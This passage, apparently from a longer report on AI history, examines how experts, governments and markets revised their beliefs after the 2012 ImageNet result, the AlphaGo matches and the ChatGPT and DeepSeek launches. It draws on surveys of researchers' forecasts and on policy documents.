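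Google seems to have bought Hinton's company before the Berkeley group had answered the sceptics. This fits Collins and Evans's idea that people further from the research become certain sooner, but Google did not need to be certain. The $44 million price was small for a company of its size, so a fair chance that the method would improve its products would have been reason enough to buy.

The wider public mostly missed the event in Florence. The New York Times ran a front-page article about deep learning about six weeks later, on 23 November, but people outside the field had nothing to try for themselves. An error rate on 1,000 categories also means little to someone who doesn't know the previous record.

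### Why earlier wins had changed little

Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, as Dotan and Milli point out. One of its researchers, Dan Cireşan, had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, and the Toronto paper cites that work. Neural networks were also improving speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia graphics cards, and Hinton told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy some. In workshop slides from June 2013, LeCun dated the arrival of deep networks in speech to 2010 (LeCun, 2013). Matthew Zeiler, who won the 2013 ImageNet contest with Clarifai, recalls that the speech results were very promising but "didn't take off publicly" as ImageNet did.

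Hsu thinks the Swiss group's wins had less influence because they came on smaller datasets. This is plausible, because other methods also did well on small, simple image sets, and success on them was weak evidence that a method could classify photographs of a thousand kinds of thing. Vision researchers could dismiss the speech results as belonging to another field. The ImageNet result was harder to dismiss because groups from Oxford, Amsterdam and Xerox had entered their own hand-designed systems in the same contest, and the organisers had barely considered neural networks when they built the dataset.

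The large margin must have helped, since researchers can put a one-point win down to careful tuning. But it can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in Florence had seen it and the veterans still objected. The sceptics seem to have accepted the score but doubted that it meant much for the problems they cared about. ImageNet was the newer contest, and for its first two years it had run as a "taster" alongside PASCAL VOC.

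Researchers could settle that doubt by trying the method on other problems, and this was unusually easy. The Toronto team published the code that ran its networks on graphics cards. The complete 2012 program stayed private until the Computer History Museum and Google released it in March 2025, but the paper was detailed enough for others to rebuild the network. The Berkeley group did so with a free software library and came within 2.2 percentage points of the original's accuracy, counting only the first guess. Other groups did not need to train a network. Researchers at KTH in Sweden took features from OverFeat, a network built at New York University, and fed them to a standard classifier. They called the results "astounding" in their paper's title. Nuit Blanche's *Deep ConvNets; "Astounding" baseline for vision* (2014) remarks that this was a rare choice of word. Unlike Boyle's readers,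 who could seldom get hold of an air pump, a vision researcher in 2013 could repeat this experiment on their own images.

Reuse is therefore probably the best explanation of why doubters gave way so fast, though the margin gave them a reason to try.

Dotan and Milli argue that the contest, besides revealing the better method, persuaded researchers to judge methods under conditions that favoured deep networks. These networks do best with a great deal of data and computing power. ImageNet supplied the data and did not penalise entries for the computing they used. A contest that rewarded learning from few examples, or reasoning about causes, might have had a different winner.

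One contest could not show that deep networks were better in general, but vision researchers mostly adopted a narrower belief, that learned features would beat hand-designed ones at recognising objects. That belief held up. The Berkeley result extended it to a small dataset, although only after training on ImageNet, and by 2014 the winning ImageNet error had fallen to 6.7 percent. Researchers also came to hope, with much less checking, that a better ImageNet score would mean better performance on other vision tasks. In 2019 a paper at a leading vision conference pointed out that nobody had systematically tested this.

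## The AlphaGo matches, 2015 to 2017

Between October 2015 and May 2017, the Go program AlphaGo won formal matches against the European champion, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, and the world's top-ranked player. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. Most of the public had missed the 2012 ImageNet result, but tens of millions of people watched AlphaGo's second match live, and two days after it ended the South Korean government announced a large AI fund. Many writers also credit the match with prompting China's 2017 national AI plan, but the evidence is mixed.

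### The three matches

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Silver and Hassabis (2016) write in *AlphaGo* that computers still played only as well as amateurs before their own program, nearly half a century later.

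DeepMind held the first match privately at its London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, in all five formal games, becoming the first program to beat a professional on equal terms. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time, but many press accounts left this out. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016, when its paper appeared in *Nature*. The referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, had expected Fan to win. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Manning says that when he played through the games afterwards, he couldn't tell which player was the computer.

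Fan held the professional rank of 2 dan, where the highest is 9. Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles, was a 9 dan. He played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth, and Lee won the fourth. Every game ended in a resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In May 2017 a stronger version beat the 19-year-old Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China.

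The closed match let DeepMind test AlphaGo against a professional before risking a public loss. Even so, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, said before the Seoul match that DeepMind had "a lot of reputation riding on this bet".

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. The policy network suggested promising moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time, against a previous record of 44 percent. It then improved by trial and error, playing thousands of games against other versions of itself. The value network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. To choose a move, AlphaGo simulated the rest of the game many times, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network limited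 the search to promising moves, and the value network evaluated positions without following every line to the end. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best in the simulations.

Reporters often compared the match with the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's computer Deep Blue. According to Silver and Hassabis, Deep Blue depended much more on brute force, examining thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo. It also relied on chess knowledge supplied by experts. After the Fan match, the AI researcher Bart Selman thought that AlphaGo was the more significant advance in technique, but that Deep Blue still led in performance because it had beaten the best human (quoted in Conn, 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*). The Seoul match largely removed that reservation.

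During the match, the commentator Michael Redmond said it would be interesting to see a program come up with "something that's brand new" (Future of Life Institute, 2016). AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game came close to that. It went against the conventions of Go so plainly that DeepMind's own commentator in London, who knew both the game and the technology, was taken aback and paused. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), someone from DeepMind recalls spending the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be, and not realizing how unexpected the move was until articles and even T-shirts about it appeared.

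Observers took move 37 as evidence that a program trained on human games could do more than imitate them. A win alone would not have shown this, because a program could also win by playing ordinary moves with fewer mistakes. But one move in one game is weak evidence of creativity, and the move may be famous partly because AlphaGo won. Later evidence was stronger. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play and over time replaced some standard opening sequences with its own. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that professionals now study AlphaGo's games for ideas.

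### What people had expected

People who followed computer Go had given dates, odds or bets before the Seoul match.

| Who | When | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | 2007 | About ten years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the trend in programs' strength | 2011 | Better than any human in about four years |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" until a program won without a handicap |
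| Michael Bowling, who built a near-perfect poker program | Early 2015 | At most five years |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, who solved draughts | January 2016 | Would bet on Lee, though AlphaGo might catch up in a year or two |
| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation | January 2016 | Even odds |
| Lee Sedol | January 2016 | "I am confident that I can win" |

People quote Coulom's remark most often. He made it at a tournament in Tokyo where programs still needed a head start against professionals, and he added that he did not like to make predictions. DeepMind met his condition within two years. Hsu had said much the same in 2007, when ten years was nearly right. Some specialists were hopeful in 2014. That July, *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) presented randomised search, the family of methods that includes Monte Carlo tree search, as a way programs might "finally master" the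 game.

AI researchers seem to have changed their minds mostly in January 2016, when they read about the closed match. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, told Conn that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Stuart Russell of Berkeley was no longer confident that humans would stay ahead for long, and Selman thought superhuman play was now within reach. All three were virtual witnesses in Shapin's sense, because they relied on a paper and the game records.

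Top Go players mostly changed their minds in March 2016. Hyung Gu Lynn wrote during the match that Lee and other leading professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory. After losing the second game, Lee said he was "nearly speechless".

It was reasonable to expect Lee to win. Fan was a much weaker player and had still won two informal games against AlphaGo. Chess also suggested that going from beating grandmasters to beating the world champion would be slow, since Deep Blue and its predecessors started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. Schaeffer used this comparison to explain why he would bet on Lee. But the published games were from October, and DeepMind had five months to improve AlphaGo before the match in Seoul.

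### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued between the Fan and Lee matches that the result was less sudden than people said. He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts had expected, so the claim that they had thought success was a decade away relied on a few quotable remarks. Other remarks suggested it was closer. Before the announcement, Brundage and others had said on Twitter that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified. Bowling had given Brundage the five-year limit at a conference a year earlier. Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 was off by one year.

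Progress in computer Go had also picked up in the months before AlphaGo was announced. A program from one or two researchers at Facebook gained two or three ranks on a popular Go server by using neural networks. An experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached an even higher rank, reportedly also by using neural networks.

Brundage thought much of the remaining jump came from resources. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, and the largest version of AlphaGo in the paper ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics cards, reportedly far more than any earlier Go program had used. In the paper's tests, adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional. The largest version's lead over Crazy Stone therefore partly reflects the difference between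 a large company's budget and a single programmer's.

Brundage was right about the missing forecasts, and the resources behind AlphaGo explain much of its success. But hardware cannot explain all of it. A version running on a single machine lost only one of about 500 games against the best other programs, and AlphaGo's policy network could beat strong programs without any search. Brundage accepted that the networks had probably added some playing strength even on equal hardware.

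He reported two of the optimistic forecasts on his list, Bowling's estimate and a similar consensus at a gathering of game-AI specialists, only after the result was known, so both are open to hindsight bias. Yamashita made his forecast well before the event, but progress in computer Go then slowed, so a similar forecast made in early 2015 would probably have named a later year. Some specialists were less surprised than the press suggested, but it is impossible to say how many.

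According to Brundage, the specialists at the gathering had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been sensible for teams like his own. He did not foresee that a rich company would assign a large team to the problem, and he could not have learned that by studying Go programs.

### South Korea's fund

South Korea responded fastest. Two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye met officials and AI experts at what The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls a "hastily-arranged meeting". Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call and announced a council of about 20 officials and civilian experts to oversee research policy. The same day, the government promised 1 trillion won, about $840 million, for AI by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung, LG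 and Hyundai, agreed to set up a research centre, and GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the government would fund its core projects.

Officials could not have prepared it all in two days. From August to December 2015, a state research institute studied how to make the country more competitive in AI, which led to a report for the national science advisory council, *Proposal on National Competitiveness Elevation and Business Innovation Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (Oh, Yoon and colleagues, 2015). In January 2016 the Korea Economic Daily reported that the government would put 30 billion won into AI technology that year. On 14 March, with the match still unfinished, China News Service (2016) relayed Korean reports that the science ministry had set up a five-person AI team, which had started work the week before, when the match began. According to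 those reports, a large support plan and a research institute were due the following month.

The match therefore brought forward an announcement that was already coming, and probably enlarged it. One trillion won over five years averages 200 billion a year, more than six times the January figure, although the two sums may not cover the same things. An official told the Korean press that AlphaGo's victory had led the government to think hard about AI policy. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, later told the New Zealand Herald that investing in AI had become a "popular government catchphrase" after the match, and that officials had paid it little attention before. He exaggerates the earlier neglect, but as an outsider he had less reason than a minister to flatter the policy.

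The "fourth industrial revolution", a slogan for the merging of digital and physical technologies, was on the World Economic Forum's agenda in January 2016, before the match. Japan's science and technology agency, JST, links the slogan's later prominence in South Korea to the "AlphaGo shock". Park's new council was to overhaul all government research, not only AI. At a meeting on science strategy five months after the match, the government made AI a national strategic project and gave it 768 billion won. According to Lee Dong-wook of the country's science planning institute, ministries and companies then competed hard for the money, and some relabelled existing projects as AI.

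### China's "Sputnik moment"

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 output target of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, for the core AI industry. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) quotes an estimate that the industry's output in 2016 was around 10 billion yuan.

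The best-known explanation is that AlphaGo gave China a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the United States felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), writes that the Seoul match drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and that China "plunged into an artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. He notes that China's national AI plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat.

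Many publications repeat the claim that AlphaGo galvanised Chinese politicians, but they depend on few witnesses. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) and Ding all take it from the same New York Times article, which attributes it to two professors who had advised on the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations later stated it as fact. The professors were close enough to know, but they were speaking more than a year after the Seoul match, and advisers to a new plan have a reason to make its origin sound momentous. Kai-Fu Lee has an interest too, since he runs a venture capital fund in Beijing that invests in the kind of company the excitement would benefit, though he concedes that it didn't quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik.

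Viewing figures and search counts are evidence of the "fever", but weaker evidence of how officials reacted. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. The order of events helps in judging whether the match changed policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council launches "Made in China 2025" and "Internet Plus", two broad industrial policies |
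| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | The government publishes a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | Senior scientists propose a national AI programme, and the leadership decides to draft a plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
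| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

The entry on the drafting decision comes from a briefing that Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave the day after the plan came out. China's State Council Information Office (2017) published the transcript. Li said that Xu Kuangdi and other members of the national academies had submitted their proposal in July 2016, and that the leadership quickly adopted it. Hundreds of experts then worked on the plan.

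The Ke Jie match cannot have been the origin of the plan, because drafting had begun ten months earlier. The short gap between Ke's defeat and the plan, which makes Kai-Fu Lee's account so neat, was a coincidence, or at most a reason the plan got so much attention. Ding misdates the match to May 2016, which would put it before the scientists' proposal instead of long after it.

China's leaders also made it harder for the Ke match to excite the public. Censors told Chinese websites that it "may not be broadcast live in any form", according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017), although official media covered the event extensively. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, thinks officials may have imposed the ban because Google was a sensitive subject, having left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking. Ding suggests that officials feared the match would hurt national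 pride. By contrast, hundreds of millions of Chinese people had reportedly followed the earlier match in Seoul.

People also had less to learn from the Ke match by then. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a Go teacher in Wuzhen said that Lee Sedol's defeat had given him a sense of crisis, but that he was now "indifferent to the results".

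The Seoul match remains a possible cause, since it came four months before the scientists' proposal, but China may have been heading for a national AI plan anyway. Officials introduced the AI plan of May 2016 as a way to carry out the Internet Plus policy of 2015, according to a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET. They are unlikely to have conceived the whole document in the ten weeks after the match. Ding traces the megaprojects and the emphasis on home-grown technology back to a plan of 2006. He also notes that local governments had begun planning for AI before the national plan appeared. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion fund a month before it.

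*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) places the plan in this tradition. Rogier Creemers calls it "not a moonshot" because it has a long list of aims instead of one clear goal, and some of those aims were included to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. His co-authors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, drove the plan partly to stay relevant. If they are right, AlphaGo may have given the ministry a useful argument for a plan it wanted for its own reasons.

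The American reports cannot have prompted the drafting either, since the first appeared three months after it began. They could still have shaped the plan's contents, and some analysts have noticed similarities between the two. Baidu searches for AI also rose sharply again when the first report came out. Ding thinks Chinese officials may have treated US strategy as a template, but admits that Western analysts tend to assume others react to events as they would.

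AI's omission from the original megaprojects is evidence that the match did not change leaders' minds overnight. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) records that four months after the Seoul match, AI was not on a list of fifteen national priorities that included quantum communication and neuroscience, though the wider five-year plan for science gave it a prominent place. AI was added to the list seven months later. This looks more like the result of a campaign by scientists and ministries than a sudden decision at the top, though AlphaGo may well have helped the campaigners. The text of Xu's proposal would be better evidence than any later interview, especially if Xu gave the match as a reason.

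*This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng 2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang to argue that international capital and a state intent on development talk about AI in converging ways, while the politics of AI varies with the interests involved. Despite its title, the paper does not try to prove the causal claim. This convergence may help explain why the Sputnik story spread so easily. Whether or not the story was accurate, it gave investors a reason to expect a boom and officials a reason to spend.

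The Seoul match probably made AI a higher priority in Beijing and the scientists' proposal easier to accept. China would very likely have had some national AI plan without the match, but perhaps a later or less ambitious one.

### The military reading

The Chinese armed forces left an earlier record of their reaction. In April 2016, within weeks of the Seoul match, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, took part in a workshop on the match and its implications for military command and decision-making. The published summary has AlphaGo in its title, so the evidence for this link does not depend on anyone's memory.

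Kania writes that an AlphaGo match influenced the thinking of the People's Liberation Army about AI, although the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars. According to her, military writers saw the match as a turning point because it suggested that AI could do complex analysis and planning like that done by commanders. Some expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when fighting would become too fast for human minds and keeping people in control of weapons could become a handicap.

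In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a programme to keep ahead through new technology. Ding reports that China's military responded by deciding to invest more in AI, and that it had done so before the AlphaGo match. The match seems to have changed what officers thought AI might be used for, by drawing their attention from robots and weapons to the work of commanders.

The Seoul match was weak evidence that machines would eventually help to plan military operations. Both players in Go see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise by playing thousands of complete games against itself. A commander has to act on incomplete and often false information, against an enemy who can do things no rule book lists, and nobody can fight the same war thousands of times to learn from the results. Officers who drew that conclusion may have been right, but they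 could not learn from a board game how soon it would happen or how far to trust the machines' advice.

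## The launches of ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek R1 in 2025

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use online for free. It started a race among the largest technology companies. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved hard mathematics and programming problems and that anyone could download. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. In both cases, most of what surprised people was already on sale or published. Developers had been using ChatGPT's predecessors for more than two years, and DeepSeek had published its figure for training costs a month before the market fell.

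### What was new in ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. OpenAI opened an early model of this kind, GPT-3, to selected developers in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. GPT-3 could write essays and simple code, but it was awkward to use because it had learned to continue text rather than answer questions. Given a question, it might reply with three more, as if completing a list.

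In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions better. Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*, a report from the day of the launch, described ChatGPT as based on InstructGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the two models siblings and described the added training. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train another model to predict which answers people would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well. The underlying language model, the most expensive part of ChatGPT, came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT's release.

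The tuning made a visible difference. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then answered as if the visit had happened. OpenAI chose this example, but it also listed faults, including plausible but wrong answers and a tendency to fail on one phrasing of a question and succeed on another.

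Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that it differed little from earlier models on standard benchmarks. If so, researchers who had been using those models had little reason to revise their technical estimates when it launched on 30 November 2022. But most people, including many researchers in other parts of AI, had not been using them.

### Users and rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and said it wanted feedback. Five days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than they had seen in any other consumer application. These figures measure use, and people could use ChatGPT without having an opinion about the future of AI.

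Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released a free public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on research papers. Like ChatGPT, Galactica wrote fluently and made things up, but Meta withdrew the demo after three days of criticism. One likely reason for the difference in reception is that Meta offered Galactica for scientific writing, where an invented reference is a serious fault, whereas ChatGPT's users could ask for a poem or a recipe and judge the answer themselves.

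Google already understood the technology behind ChatGPT better than almost anyone. It had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 without releasing it widely, and in June 2022 one of its engineers told the press that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Yet in December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to CNBC, Google's leaders told staff that month that the company had similar capabilities but faced a greater risk to its reputation from wrong answers. Their technical beliefs seem to have changed very little. They learned from ChatGPT that a competitor was willing to release a chatbot and that the public would tolerate its mistakes.

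Investors soon treated chatbots as important to Google's business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value on 8 February. Microsoft's further investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023 and reportedly worth $10 billion, is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and The Wall Street Journal had reported advanced talks about more money in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

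### Three surveys of researchers

The best evidence about experts comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research project, has run since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which happened to fall before and after ChatGPT's launch.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
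|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2016 | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Who received invitations | Authors at two machine learning conferences | Authors at the same two conferences | Authors at those two and four more publication venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

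The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching the milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the average curve reaches 50 percent, so they are not a typical respondent's answer, although people often call them the median forecast.

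The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the next survey. The earlier trend explains almost none of this second change, which Grace and colleagues found to be statistically significant among respondents who answered with years (p = 0.0001).

But respondents also estimated when particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in under a year if it chose to. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved earlier by an average of only 1.0 year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 moving later. If researchers now expected human-level machines 13 years sooner, it is odd that they expected most of the intermediate tasks at nearly the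 same time as before.

### Why the dates moved so differently

Part of the gap arises because respondents in 2023 expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had little room to move. If people expected a task in 2030 when asked in 2022, and in 2029 when asked in 2023, the wait measured from 2023 shrank from seven years to six, or by a seventh. The wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. That change is thirteen times larger in years, but only two or three times larger as a proportion of the wait.

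*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, shows that the average 2023 curve reaches 20 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2047 but doesn't reach 80 percent until 2110. Where a curve is this flat, a modest change in probability moves the date by many years. If the curve flattens steadily, those figures put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 between 56 and 74 percent, compared with 50 percent in the 2022 round. The shift of thirteen years therefore sounds much less dramatic when expressed as a rise of 6 to 24 percentage points in the chance by 2060. The date for a 10 percent chance moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

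Wording strongly affects these forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This can't easily explain the change between rounds, because both rounds used both versions, and even 34 years was less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The question about occupations casts more doubt on the forecasts. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet respondents put the milestone for occupations about 70 years after the one for tasks. The date for occupations also moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023, so it swings widely even when nothing obvious has happened. Adamczewski combined the two questions, took the median instead of the mean, and got 2073 for the 2023 round. He also found that the 2047 date for tasks had received far more publicity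 than the later date for occupations.

Different people answered in each round, so a change in the sample could look like a change of mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. To explain the 13-year shift, though, optimists would have had to become much more common among respondents between 2022 and 2023. The four added venues did not cause such an increase, because respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else. One of the larger differences between groups was that people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. Even if the sample had gone from containing none of these people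 to containing only them, the difference would not account for the full shift.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. ChatGPT might still have made enthusiasts more likely to reply, and nobody can rule that out because 85 percent of those invited did not reply.

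The forecasts for individual tasks are better evidence of the cause, because chatbots have no bearing on some of the tasks. Grace and colleagues found the largest shifts for writing a best-selling novel, translating a newly discovered language, winning a university mathematics competition and writing simple Python code. Forecasts for tasks such as assembling LEGO, folding laundry and playing the video game StarCraft barely moved or moved later. This is the pattern to expect if language models changed people's minds.

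Writing a good high-school history essay is an exception. It is near the laundry end of the ranking, although chatbots were already writing passable essays in 2023. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, including any that machines could already do, but respondents could only estimate how far off a task was, not report that machines could already do it. A respondent who thinks machines can nearly do a task may also write "two years" in each survey, which gives a later date every time. The average of 1.0 year therefore probably understates how much researchers revised their views of language tasks.

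Even so, the surveys cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect. The preprint lists other events between the rounds: the release of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, chatbots from Google and Microsoft, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, and the first moves by governments to regulate it. GPT-4 was a technical advance over anything available in summer 2022, so a researcher who ignored the chatbot craze and read only GPT-4's test results would have had good reason to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner.

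The surveys also don't show that experts consistently anticipated progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which 296 researchers expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Yet AI Impacts' later respondents gave later dates than its 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks included in both surveys. Shifts of a year or two in either direction seem normal, so a 13-year shift stands out, but this variation also suggests that the exact number doesn't mean much.

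AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a subtitle that includes the words "sooner than we thought", so the shift of 2023 lasted. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel in April and May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and forecasters with excellent records expected it in 2047. These dates aren't directly comparable with the 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, because the panel's question left out physical work and its dates don't account for the chance that it never happens.

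That panel does have the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and forecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74 percent of all participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. AI Impacts has no such record for 2022 and 2023, so it is unclear whether many researchers changed their views slightly or a few changed them a lot. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress.

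### Public reversals in 2023

Some well-known researchers announced that they had changed their minds. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" from becoming smarter than people, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, told a US Senate committee in July that human-level AI, which had seemed decades or even centuries away, might now be only years or decades off.

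Both men were describing their old views from memory. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who has written about machine thought since the 1970s, had published his before he changed his mind. In The Economist in June 2022, he reported asking GPT-3 absurd questions and called its answers "cluelessly clueless". A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing, and that he found this traumatic. He had already tried a language model when he wrote the Economist article, so using one was not enough to persuade him. Either better models changed his mind, or seeing so many other people take them seriously did.

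Hinton's change of mind also seems to have come from models other than ChatGPT. He credited GPT-4 and, before that, PaLM, an unreleased Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. He had seen such systems inside Google while the public had nothing to try. The public excitement gave him an audience. His resignation also shows that a researcher's employer can affect what they say, so some of the reversals of 2023 may have been older views that people now felt able to voice.

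LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not change his mind. In January 2023 he said, fairly, that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" as technology, and he went on arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. News coverage favors scientists who change their minds, so the surveys are a better guide to the field's views than a list of converts.

### DeepSeek's paper and DeepSeek's app

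In DeepSeek's case, the surprise was about cost. On 26 December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose language model that performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier. According to the accompanying technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The H800 was a restricted version of a leading Nvidia chip, made to comply with American export rules.

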